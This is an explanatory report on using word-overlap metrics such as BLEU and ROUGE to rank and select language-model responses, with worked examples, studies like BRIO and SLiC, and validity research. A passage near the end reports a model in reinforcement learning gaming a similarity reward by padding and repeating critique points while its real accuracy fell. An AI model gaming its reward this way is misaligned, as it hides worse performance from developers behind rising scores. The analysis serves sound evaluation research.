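Lin illustrates the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share one 2-gram with the reference, so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal. On ROUGE-L, the first candidate scores 3/4 and the second, which reverses who killed whom, scores 2/4.

### An example where overlap favours the dangerous answer

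Suppose someone asks whether they can take two drugs together, and the reference is "No, you should not take these two drugs together." The model writes two candidates.

- Candidate A: "Yes, you should take these two drugs together."
- Candidate B: "Avoid combining them."

If we ignore case and punctuation, the reference has nine words and A has eight. All of A's words except "yes" are in the reference, so seven match. Five of its seven 2-grams match, all except "yes you" and "should take". Three of its six 3-grams match, and two of its five 4-grams. The product of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5 is 1/8, and its fourth root is 0.59. Multiplying this by the brevity penalty, which is exp(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, gives a BLEU score of 0.52.

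For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "you should take these two drugs together", with seven words. F1 is therefore 14/17, or 0.82.

B shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. Both metrics give "no" and "not", the two words that reverse the meaning, no more weight than any other two words. A developer who selected responses by either metric would train the model to recommend a dangerous combination.

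Adding a second reference, "Avoid combining these drugs", raises B's ROUGE-L score against the closer reference to 0.57, but A still scores 0.82. B would outscore A only if a reference used almost exactly B's words.

### Scoring a single response

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. They add up the matches and the n-gram counts over all sentences, and only then divide to get the four precisions and take their geometric mean. A test set with thousands of sentences will contain some matching 4-grams, so none of the precisions is zero.

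A single response often has no matching 4-gram, which makes the whole product zero. A third candidate, C, is "No, never take those drugs together." It is correct and shares four of its six words with the reference, but only one 2-gram and nothing longer. Its BLEU score is therefore zero, the same as for a response with no matches. If A and C were the system's answers in a two-sentence test set, with the same reference for both, the pooled counts would give a BLEU score of 0.31. C's lack of matching 4-grams would lower that score but not make it zero.

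Smoothing avoids the zeros. One simple method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision. C's precisions of 4/6, 1/5, 0/4 and 0/3 then become 5/7, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4. The table shows the effect on all three candidates.

| Candidate | BLEU | Smoothed BLEU | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, you should take these two drugs together." | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
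| C: "No, never take those drugs together." | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| B: "Avoid combining them." | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing separates B and C, and A still scores highest. But it makes the scores somewhat arbitrary. B has no 4-grams, so adding 1 to the numerator and denominator gives it a perfect 4-gram precision of 1/1. Other smoothing methods add smaller amounts or leave the 1-gram precision unchanged, and they can rank close candidates differently. A developer who selects responses with BLEU should record which smoothing method they used.

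### Ranking candidates against a known reference

The most direct way to select responses with BLEU or ROUGE is to score each candidate against the prompt's reference response. But no candidate can score higher than the reference itself, which the developer could train on instead.

One reason to score candidates anyway is that training on the reference alone can't teach the model to compare its own responses, as *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues for summarisation. A model that fitted the references perfectly would give every other summary a probability of zero, whether it was nearly as good or nonsense. Real models never fit them perfectly, but ordinary fine-tuning gives them no direct information about which of two imperfect summaries is better.

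They tested this by using BART, a language model, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article they took the candidate summaries with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores, which averaged 54.0 and 33.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. BART gave the higher-scoring summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely more than chance.

Poor ranking matters because a model's output depends on the probabilities it assigns. Summarisation systems often use beam search, which extends several promising partial texts in parallel and returns the finished text with the highest probability. When Liu and colleagues widened the search from 4 parallel texts to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.3 to 42.8 because the wider search found more texts to which BART assigned too high a probability.

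BRIO trains the model to rank its own candidates. The fine-tuned model first writes several summaries of each training article, and the developer sorts them by ROUGE score against the reference, best first. Let f(S) be the log-probability of summary S, divided by a power of its length so that long summaries aren't at a disadvantage. For every pair in which S_i ranks above S_j, the loss is

max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + (j − i) · λ).

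The loss for a pair of summaries is zero when the better summary's f value is higher by at least λ for each place that separates them in the ranking. For example, let λ be 0.1 and let three summaries, from best to worst, have f values of −1.0, −0.8 and −1.5. The second has a higher value than the first, so that pair has a loss of −0.8 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and far enough apart, so their loss is zero.

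This loss affects only the relative probabilities of the candidates. A model trained on it alone loses the ability to write, though it can still choose among another model's summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore train BRIO with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference and add the ranking loss, with weight γ, to provide comparisons that the reference lacks. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 without the ranking loss to 46.0 at γ = 1 and 47.8 at γ = 100, then fell to 46.8 at γ = 1,000.

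The trained model ranked the better of the two test summaries first 79.6% of the time. Increasing the search width to 100 now raised its ROUGE-1 score slightly, to 48.2. A second round of training, using new candidates from the improved model, gave a score of 48.0 at the normal width.

Candidates can also help when the references contain errors. In the CNN and Daily Mail test set, 331 of 11,490 reference summaries include the phrase "click here", left over from web pages. Fine-tuning on the references alone teaches a model to reproduce such errors. BART wrote the phrase in 96 summaries, while the BRIO model never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores, so the ranking loss made them less probable.

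These gains are partly circular, because Liu and colleagues ranked the training candidates by ROUGE and then tested the model with ROUGE. They also measured BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's internal representations and so gives credit for synonyms. The BERTScore rose from 27.4 to 32.1, and they conclude that the model was not exploiting weaknesses of one metric. This check is useful but limited, because BERTScore also measures similarity to the same reference.

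Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at Google, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. To avoid training on the metric they would later report, they measured similarity in their main version by comparing the model's internal representations of the candidate response and the reference, over spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. These representations also depend on the prompt, which ROUGE scores don't.

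The loss is simpler than BRIO's. SLiC picks a random pair of candidates, y₊ being closer to the reference than y₋, and minimises

max(0, β − log π(y₊ | x) + log π(y₋ | x)).

A second term keeps the model close to the fine-tuned one. Two versions of this term, a KL divergence penalty and continued ordinary fine-tuning on the reference, worked about equally well. Without either, about 85% of the gain remained.

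Researchers compared variants of SLiC on four summarisation datasets, using a combined ROUGE score. SLiC improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.26% when it measured similarity with ROUGE, and by 3.20% when it used the model's internal representations. Counting shared words therefore worked as well as comparing representations when the results were scored with ROUGE.

In a separate comparison of losses, the simple ranking loss gained 4.27%. A version that required a larger margin when the similarities differed more gained 3.63%, and a loss that maximised the expected similarity gained 3.47%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of their scores. This suits BLEU and ROUGE, whose absolute values mean little for a single response.

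SLiC also reduced repetition. On summaries of Reddit posts, 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's outputs repeated a phrase back to back, compared with 0.12% after SLiC with the same search settings. SLiC improved models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, but the size of the improvement varied by task. For the largest model, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 48.0 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles but only from 49.6 to 49.8 on a set of BBC articles.

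Both methods turn a dataset of prompts and references into preference pairs without asking anyone for a preference. A good summary or translation has to cover much the same content as the reference, so similarity to the reference is a reasonable guide to which candidate is better. But for the question about the two drugs, the same procedure would rank A above B and teach the model to prefer the dangerous answer.

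### Selecting without a reference

Minimum Bayes risk selection replaces the missing reference with the model's other candidates. It keeps the candidate that is on average most similar to the rest,

pick = the y_i with the highest value of (1/(N − 1)) · Σ u(y_i, y_j), summed over all j other than i,

where N is the number of candidates and u is any similarity measure, such as ROUGE-L.

The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. The developer doesn't know the ideal response, so they use the model's probability for each response as the probability that it is the ideal one. If the loss from choosing y when the ideal is y* is 1 − u(y, y*), the response with the lowest expected loss is the one with the highest expected similarity to the ideal. A candidate's average similarity to the other candidates estimates this expected similarity.

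In an example with three candidates, X, Y and Z, the similarity is 0.6 between X and Y, 0.5 between X and Z, and 0.2 between Y and Z.

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.35 |

The method picks X, which lies between the other two.

*Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) points out that self-consistency, a form of majority voting, is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding. If the utility u is 1 when two responses reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the method picks a response with the most common answer.

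Selection by consensus is less prone than best-of-n with a reward model to choosing a strange response that the reward model would overrate, because such a response has little in common with the other candidates and gets a low average score. For the same reason, consensus also passes over a rare good response. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 30% of the time, a majority vote among five candidates is right only 16% of the time, while a perfect scorer choosing from the same five would be right 83% of the time. Voting does better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then be the most common one without being a majority.

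With a surface-overlap metric as u, the consensus also depends more on wording than on meaning. Suppose the three candidates for the drug question are A, B and the exact text of the reference. B and the reference text give the right advice, while A gives dangerous advice. The ROUGE-L similarity is 0.82 between A and the reference text, and zero between B and each of the others. A and the reference text tie with an average similarity of 0.41 to the other two candidates, so the choice between a dangerous answer and a safe one is arbitrary.

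### Judges and ROUGE as similarity measures

Minimum Bayes risk selection had long been used for translation and summarisation. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tried it on open-ended requests with different similarity measures. Their main measure was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade responses. Given the prompt, a candidate and a reference response, it scores the candidate from 1 to 5. They scored each candidate with every other candidate in turn as the reference.

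Five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models generated 30 candidates per prompt. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. AlpacaEval measures the length-adjusted percentage of wins against GPT-4's answers to 805 requests, and MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations out of 10. GPT-4o judged both.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval (points) | MT-Bench |
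|---|---|---|
| Consensus by Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-30 by Prometheus, without references | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| Consensus by BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Consensus by ROUGE-1 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |

Prometheus did much better when it judged pairs than when it marked each candidate alone. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Judges may be more accurate when they have a response to compare with, even an imperfect one, and averaging 29 marks reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Judging pairs takes 870 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 30. ROUGE-1 F1 gives the same score whichever response in a pair is the reference, so it needs 435 comparisons, each of which takes almost no computation.

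ROUGE improved all five models slightly, although its scores don't depend on the prompt. Part of the gain may come from the weak baseline. On two of the Llama 2 models, ROUGE-1 consensus raised AlpacaEval scores by 1.85 points, but sampling just one response raised them by 1.50 when each token was drawn only from the most probable tokens that together held half the probability.

Wu and colleagues also ran best-of-30 with Starling-RM-7B, a conventional reward model. This raised the MT-Bench score by 0.34, slightly more than consensus by Prometheus did and three times as much as consensus by ROUGE. They suggest that Starling's continuous scores can separate candidates that Prometheus gives the same whole-number score.

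### Fine-tuning on the consensus picks

Comparing every candidate with every other is slow when a model is in use, so developers have instead trained models on the responses these comparisons select. According to Wu and colleagues, Finkelstein and colleagues improved translation models by fine-tuning them on their own consensus picks. Guangyu Yang and colleagues were the first to use DPO for this purpose, and their translation models recovered much of the benefit of consensus selection while generating only one response.

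Wu and colleagues applied the DPO approach to general requests. They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 on 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of responses written by GPT-3.5. Then they ran three rounds of training, each with 3,000 new prompts. In each round, the current model generated 12 candidates per prompt, and they used the candidates with the highest and lowest average similarity as a preference pair for DPO.

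The table shows results after three rounds, with each model writing one response by greedy decoding. For comparison, the second row shows ordinary fine-tuning on 12,000 UltraChat responses, which matches the number of prompts used in the other experiments, counting their initial fine-tuning.

| Training | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
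| Fine-tuning on 12,000 references | 6.4 | 9.4 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| DPO, pairs by Prometheus without references | 6.4 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| DPO, pairs by Prometheus consensus | 8.9 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| DPO, pairs by ROUGE-1 consensus | 5.4 | 8.3 | 5.67 | 5.91 |

The published ROUGE results seem to have two columns swapped, because as printed they give the 7B model 8.31 on MT-Bench and the 13B model 5.67 on AlpacaEval. The table in this report uses the order that fits the starting scores.

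Training on consensus by Prometheus worked well. On MT-Bench, a single response from either trained model scored higher than the best of 30 candidates from the starting model, chosen with Prometheus. Training on consensus by ROUGE barely helped, with scores peaking in the second round and then falling. It did worse than fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses on three of the four measures, and better only on the 7B model's MT-Bench score.

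ROUGE helped somewhat in choosing a response to show but hardly at all in choosing training data. This may be partly because, for an open-ended request, the candidate with the least overlap may just be the most unusual, and DPO teaches the model to avoid it whether or not it is bad. Sampling may also explain part of the difference. ROUGE's gain in choosing what to show was measured against greedy decoding, and some of it came from sampling alone, so selection produced less improvement to pass on to the model than the measured gain.

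Training on pairs of responses worked much better than training on single responses when the judge was good. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on only the response ranked highest by Prometheus consensus. After three rounds, it scored 6.5 on AlpacaEval and 5.51 on MT-Bench, about the same as with the 12,000 references and well below the DPO result. RSO likewise outperformed fine-tuning on the best candidates.

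A strong outside judge is not essential. When the chat version of Llama-3-8B supplied the ratings for training a Llama-3-8B model, the trained model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.52, compared with 7.55 when Prometheus supplied them.

For summaries, *BRIDO* (2025) combines consensus with BRIO's training method. It ranks candidates by their ROUGE similarity to each other and to the reference, then trains the model with a ranking loss and ordinary fine-tuning. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the source article doesn't support. A summary can contain hallucinations and still have a high ROUGE score against the reference. Invented details are likely to differ between candidates, which lowers a summary's similarity to the other candidates. The same reasoning implies that *BRIDO* can't remove an error that most candidates share, such as a common misconception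 about the article's subject.

### Removing near-duplicates

Developers also use overlap to discard text. *Self-Instruct* (2022), by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, describes a way to generate training data with GPT-3, starting from 175 tasks written by people. The model repeatedly generates new instructions, and each is added to the collection only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. This rule keeps the collection from filling up with variations on a few common requests.

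The same filter works on candidate responses. A developer who keeps several responses per prompt can go through them from the highest reward-model score to the lowest and drop any that overlaps too much with one already kept. The filter keeps whichever of two similar responses comes first, so this order keeps the one with the higher score.

When the developer compares candidates with the collection, high overlap is a reason to discard a response, although it is a reason to keep one when ranking candidates against a reference. Low overlap with the collection shows only that the wording is new. A string of random words would pass because it overlaps with almost nothing, so the developer needs another check on quality.

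Overlap is also an imperfect measure of novelty. "List three reasons to take this drug" and "List three reasons not to take this drug" have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.93, so the filter would remove one of them, although their meanings are opposite. It would keep both "Name the capital of Australia" and "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" because their similarity is below 0.2, even though they have the same answer.

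These mistakes do much less harm than mistakes in choosing a target response. If the filter wrongly removes an instruction, a large collection loses one example, and if it misses a paraphrase, the model trains on a similar request twice. Speed matters more for this task because a collection of 52,000 instructions, about the size that *Self-Instruct* produced, contains 1.35 billion pairs. Comparing them by counting words is feasible, but asking a language model to judge each pair would be far too expensive.

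## Why word overlap is a weak measure of response quality

Choosing responses by BLEU or ROUGE works only if responses that share more words with the reference also tend to be better. Researchers check this with validity studies, which measure the correlation between people's ratings of a set of texts and a metric's scores for the same texts. A correlation of 1 means the scores follow the ratings exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

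Most of these studies used translation, summarisation and dialogue systems that are now obsolete, but the metrics' formulas have hardly changed, so the causes of the errors still apply.

### Vital and trivial words count the same

A 20-word response that differs from the reference by one word near the middle matches 19 of 20 words, 17 of 19 2-grams, 15 of 18 3-grams and 13 of 17 4-grams, so its BLEU score is 0.86. The score is the same whether the response has "large" instead of "big" or gives the wrong year. A correct response in different words usually scores far lower, as with the safe answer about the two drugs.

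Replacing a word that appears in none of the reference translations with another such word also leaves a BLEU score unchanged. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) discusses a machine translation about a man's flight to Miami. Its words "when" and "taken" appear in none of the four references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change its BLEU score.

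*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) found signs that trivial words contribute much of the BLEU score. For 100 replies in Twitter conversations, BLEU with 1-grams and 2-grams had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", the correlation fell to 0.20. It should have fallen little if the metric measured meaning. However, both figures are imprecise because the sample had only 100 replies.

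*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) points out that negated summaries can still get high BLEU and ROUGE scores. The paper also compares scorers on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. BLEU correlated with those ratings at 0.31, ROUGE at 0.47, and a language model specialised for rating similarity at 0.92. The language model had an advantage because STS-B tests the task it was specialised for.

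Even a perfect measure of similarity would give high scores to some responses that contain false statements. A biography with one wrong date, for example, is very similar in meaning to the correct one.

### Reordering and paraphrase

BLEU accounts for word order only by matching n-grams of two or more words. Callison-Burch and colleagues used this to calculate how many different sentences must get the same score. Their example is a translation about a flight to Miami that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 tokens, counting punctuation, and 10 of its 17 2-grams match a reference.

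Cutting the sentence at the seven 2-grams that don't match leaves eight blocks. No matching n-gram crosses a cut, so the blocks can go in any of 8!, or 40,320, orders without losing a match. The original and a version that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm" therefore both have a BLEU score of at least 0.42. In general, a sentence with k tokens and b matching 2-grams can be arranged in (k − b)! orders this way. For some translations in an official 2005 evaluation, this number exceeded 10⁷³.

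These scrambled sentences matter little when a language model writes the candidates, because it would rarely produce them. The formula also gives fewer possible orderings as translations improve, because more 2-grams match.

Paraphrase is a more practical problem because fluent models paraphrase all the time. In the same evaluation, two systems translated an Arabic sentence about an Iranian official who refused to attend a conference. The next table gives each translation's number of matching n-grams and the two judges' ratings, out of 5, of how much of the meaning it preserved.

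| Translation | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the refusal | 27 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 3 and 2 |
| Includes the refusal | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 5 and 4 |

The better translation has "will not attend" and "interfering" where one reference has "would boycott" and "meddling". BLEU gives no credit for a synonym unless it appears in one of the references.

### One reference for many good answers

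More references would reduce this problem, and BLEU's designers intended it for long documents with several references. But Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note that translation researchers very often apply it to single sentences with one reference. ROUGE has the same problem in summarisation. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) explains that summarisation metrics were meant for several references because people disagree about what a summary should include, but common datasets such as CNN and Daily Mail provide only one.

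In translation, the source text at least limits what a good answer can contain, but a conversation has no such limit. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one speaker suggests seeing a film and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." Another sensible reply accepts the invitation and mentions a film about Turing. It gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no words with the reference, and its meaning is different too.

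To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu, a technical help forum. They gave each conversation five replies: one chosen at random from another conversation, three from dialogue systems and one from a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'. The next table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

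| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to 2-grams | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to 4-grams | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Ratings by the other half of the volunteers | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the metrics correlated statistically significantly with the human ratings on Ubuntu, and neither did ROUGE-L on Twitter. The last row shows that the raters agreed with one another, so noisy ratings can't explain the weak results.

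With 4-grams included, nearly all the replies had BLEU scores close to zero, and only four scored above one billionth. The correlation of 0.34 came from the tiny amounts that smoothing gives to shorter matches.

Word overlap is also a weak measure for long answers, because two long texts share many common words whatever they say. A bad answer therefore gets a moderate score, and a good answer whose explanation differs from the reference scores little higher. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) tested ROUGE-L on ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from Reddit, and found very little difference between the scores of trivial answers and strong ones. It concluded that ROUGE-L can't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones.

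Word overlap is an even weaker measure on ELI5, where the reference answers come from Reddit. People who answer there can read the earlier answers and may deliberately add something different. Two good answers to the same question can therefore have less in common than if they had been written independently.

### Errors in the reference, length and tokenisation

An overlap metric treats every difference from the reference as a fault in the candidate, even when the reference is wrong. The 2022 results of the annual comparison of translation metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) show that professional references can be wrong too. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) had professional translators mark the errors in human and machine translations. Most major errors had a weight of 5, and most minor ones had a weight of 1.

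For English to German, one human reference averaged 0.64 error points per segment and the other 0.91. The best machine translation averaged 0.79, so it was better than the second reference. Freitag and colleagues rechecked that reference and confirmed that it contained errors. A metric that used that reference as the standard would lower the machine translation's score wherever the machine was right and the reference was wrong.

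BLEU scores also tend to fall when a candidate is much shorter or longer than the reference. In the Twitter data, the average 1-gram BLEU score was 0.17 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.10 for the rest. Human ratings for the two groups averaged 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that chance could easily explain. If a reference is longer than the request needs, choosing responses by BLEU therefore favours padded ones.

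BLEU also depends on tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into words and punctuation. The table gives the 1-gram precision of two candidates under two such rules, measured against the reference "Take it after meals, not before."

| Candidate | Split only at spaces | Split off punctuation as well |
|---|---|---|
| "Take it after meals." | 3/4 | 5/5 |
| "Take it after food, not before." | 5/6 | 7/8 |

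If the software splits text only at spaces, "meals." with a full stop doesn't match "meals," with a comma, so the second candidate has the higher precision. If it also separates punctuation from words, the first candidate does.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that BLEU scores differed by up to 1.8 points on a scale of 100 between common configurations, mainly because researchers processed the references differently. He released SacreBLEU, a program with a fixed procedure, to make scores comparable. With the software and its settings fixed, BLEU always gives the same text the same score, which is an advantage over a judge whose provider may replace the underlying model. But BLEU can still rank a worse response above a better one.

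### Ranking systems and ranking single texts

Despite these faults, BLEU was the main measure of progress in machine translation for almost two decades. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed a scale that medical researchers use to judge how well an indirect measure, such as viral load, predicts patients' health. On this scale, a correlation of at least 0.85 is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium and below 0.70 is low.

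Most correlations between BLEU scores and human judgments were medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems, but poor when they compared single translated texts. For other kinds of generated text, such as reports from data, the correlations were poor for both whole systems and single texts. Reiter concludes that BLEU can help developers discard bad ideas while they build a translation system, but that the evidence doesn't support using it for single texts or outside translation.

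A metric that ranks individual texts poorly can still rank systems well, because random errors average out over many texts. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and scores and quality have a correlation of 0.36, as for 2-gram BLEU on Twitter. If one text is better than another by one standard deviation of quality, it gets the higher score only 61% of the time. If one system is better than another by only 0.2 standard deviations on average and each produces 2,000 texts, the better system gets the higher average score 99% of the time.

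Averaging scores doesn't remove consistent errors. In the 2005 evaluation, the Arabic-to-English entry that people ranked first came sixth of seven by BLEU. English speakers had edited its machine-generated text, so its wording probably differed from that of the other six entries, which all came from statistical systems trained on the same data. BLEU scores explained 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings among those six, but only 14% with the edited entry included. Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran, which translated using hand-written rules.

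The correlations between systems also vary widely from year to year. Reiter lists ten years of WMT results for news translation between English and German. From English to German, the correlation ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, and from German to English it ranged from 0.12 to 0.90. The type of correlation changed in 2014, but most of the swings came before that.

A few very bad systems can also inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. Almost any metric gives a terrible system a low score, and Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, gives extreme cases a lot of weight. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the 2019 WMT results and removed outliers, which they identified from the human ratings alone.

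| Translation | Systems | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The correlation rose for Gujarati because BLEU had given the outlier too high a score. Outliers can therefore make a metric look worse as well as better, so its correlation can be a poor guide to how well it ranks the remaining systems.

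Mathur and colleagues then compared 1,362 pairs of systems. Published improvements are often 1 or 2 BLEU points, and a gap of that size matched a real difference in human ratings only about half the time. Even with a gap of 3 to 5 points, human ratings did not differ significantly in about a quarter of the pairs.

They were more cautious about a popular claim that metrics fail on the best systems. For German to English, BLEU scores matched human judgments perfectly on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 with them on the top four. Such a large change from swapping one system suggests noise in a small sample, and they concluded that they couldn't settle the question with this data.

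### Choosing among one model's candidates

Selecting a training response requires ranking single texts, which is what BLEU does worst. This task is also harder than the tests in most validity studies, because the candidates come from the same model and are often similar. The replies in Liu and colleagues' study ranged in quality from random to human-written. A model's candidates for one prompt usually vary much less in quality.

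Suppose the error is the same as in the example above, but the spread of true quality is half as large. The correlation between score and quality then falls from 0.36 to 0.19, and the quality gain from picking the best of 16 falls from 0.64 to 0.17 in the original units. Halving the spread removes almost three quarters of the gain because the responses differ less in quality and the score is a less reliable guide to which are better.

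Reward models also have difficulty ranking responses of similar quality. Meta's helpfulness model for Llama 2 did little better than chance on pairs that annotators judged nearly equal. Developers need to know which scorer has smaller errors on close candidates, and validity studies on widely different texts don't measure that directly.

Callison-Burch and colleagues recommend using BLEU only to compare systems that work in similar ways, because its bias against unusual wording then affects them all about equally. Candidates from one model meet this condition better than outputs from different systems. But the bias still affects candidates unequally when they differ in style, for example if one copies phrases from the prompt that also appear in the reference and another rephrases them.

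### When a model trains to raise a similarity score

Reinforcement learning can exploit even rare flaws in a similarity score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a language model to write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. Many correct choices came with bad critiques, so the researchers also rewarded the model when its critique resembled a human-written one. To measure this, they had another language model extract the points in both critiques and compare their meaning, instead of using n-grams.

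At first, Wang and colleagues measured similarity by recall, the share of the person's points that the model's critique also made. The most accurate version in a check on 49 labelled examples used recall, and it judged 94% of the critiques correctly. But during training the model learned to write a huge number of critical points. Adding points can raise recall but never lower it, so the reward went up while the model's benchmark results got worse.

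Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also counts how many of the model's points match. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical points. This raised the similarity reward again, while the model chose the better response less often. They then instructed the model doing the comparison to check for repetition first.

Adding words to a response can never lower its ROUGE recall, so a developer who selected candidates by this score would favour long ones, and F1 is a better choice. BLEU's clipping already guards against repetition. A formula's few known weaknesses can be easier to guard against than weaknesses in a reward model that only appear during training.

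### Metrics that compare meaning

The simplest way to account for different forms of the same word is to use chrF, which counts overlapping sequences of characters instead of words, so "meddling" and "meddled" partly match. Mathur and colleagues found that chrF made fewer errors than BLEU in their comparisons, and they recommend it as a replacement. However, chrF gives little credit for synonyms such as "meddling" and "interfering", which share little more than the ending "-ing".

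BERTScore handles synonyms by using a language model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the reference is "Iran was meddling", the candidate is "Iran interfered", and the similarities are as follows.

| Candidate token | Iran | was | meddling |
|---|---|---|---|
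| Iran | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| interfered | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Precision is the average of the highest value in each row, (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90. Recall is the average of the highest value in each column, (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3 = 0.73. F1 is therefore 0.81. ROUGE-1 is 0.40 because only one word matches.

BERTScore still compares the candidate only with the reference, so it can't identify a good answer with different content. It also doesn't directly measure whether a difference matters. For example, words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because they often occur in similar contexts. Liu and colleagues tested simpler embedding metrics, in which each word has the same embedding in every context. The best had a correlation of 0.23 with human ratings on Twitter, and none was significantly correlated with them on Ubuntu, so embeddings alone don't guarantee an improvement.

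Learned metrics are trained on human ratings. COMET embeds the source text, the candidate translation and the reference, then uses the embeddings to predict the rating people would give the translation. Unbabel, which develops COMET, argues that including the source helps find errors that a comparison with the reference misses. BLEURT is also trained on ratings but uses only the candidate and the reference.

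For the 2022 results, Freitag and colleagues compared 20 metrics with the professional translators' error marks in 201 settings, covering three language pairs and four types of text. The table gives the average rank of six metrics. Metrics that did not differ significantly could share a rank.

| Metric | How it scores a translation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | Trained on human ratings | 1.20 |
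| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 1.32 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on human ratings, without a reference | 2.70 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of embeddings | 3.88 |
| chrF | Overlapping characters | 4.70 |
| BLEU | Overlapping words | 5.31 |

BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference. The trained metrics did better than BLEU on each type of text, including online chat and product descriptions, although most of their training data came from news. CometKiwi's result is perhaps the most important for response selection, because it ranked well above BLEU without using a reference. Four of the organisers worked for Unbabel, which develops COMET, but metrics from several other groups also ranked above BLEU.

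Learned metrics also have biases, some of which they share with BLEU. Mathur and colleagues tested BLEU, two other overlap metrics and two neural metrics. More than half of each metric's wrong decisions about pairs of systems were common to all five.

The 2022 evaluation also included a small test of using metrics to select translations. Freitag and colleagues trained one translation model per language pair and drew 256 candidates for each sentence. They then used different metrics to pick the candidate most similar to the others. The next table gives the average error points that the translators found in the selected translations, so lower is better.

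| Similarity measure | English to German | English to Russian | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| COMET-20 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| BLEURT-20 | 1.11 | not tested | 2.51 |

BLEU picked better translations than COMET for two of the three language pairs, although COMET generally ranks translations much more accurately. The differences may be partly due to chance. But picking from 256 candidates also favours translations that the metric overrates, and a neural metric may overrate fluent translations with errors that BLEU doesn't particularly reward. So a metric that correlates better with human ratings won't necessarily pick better translations.

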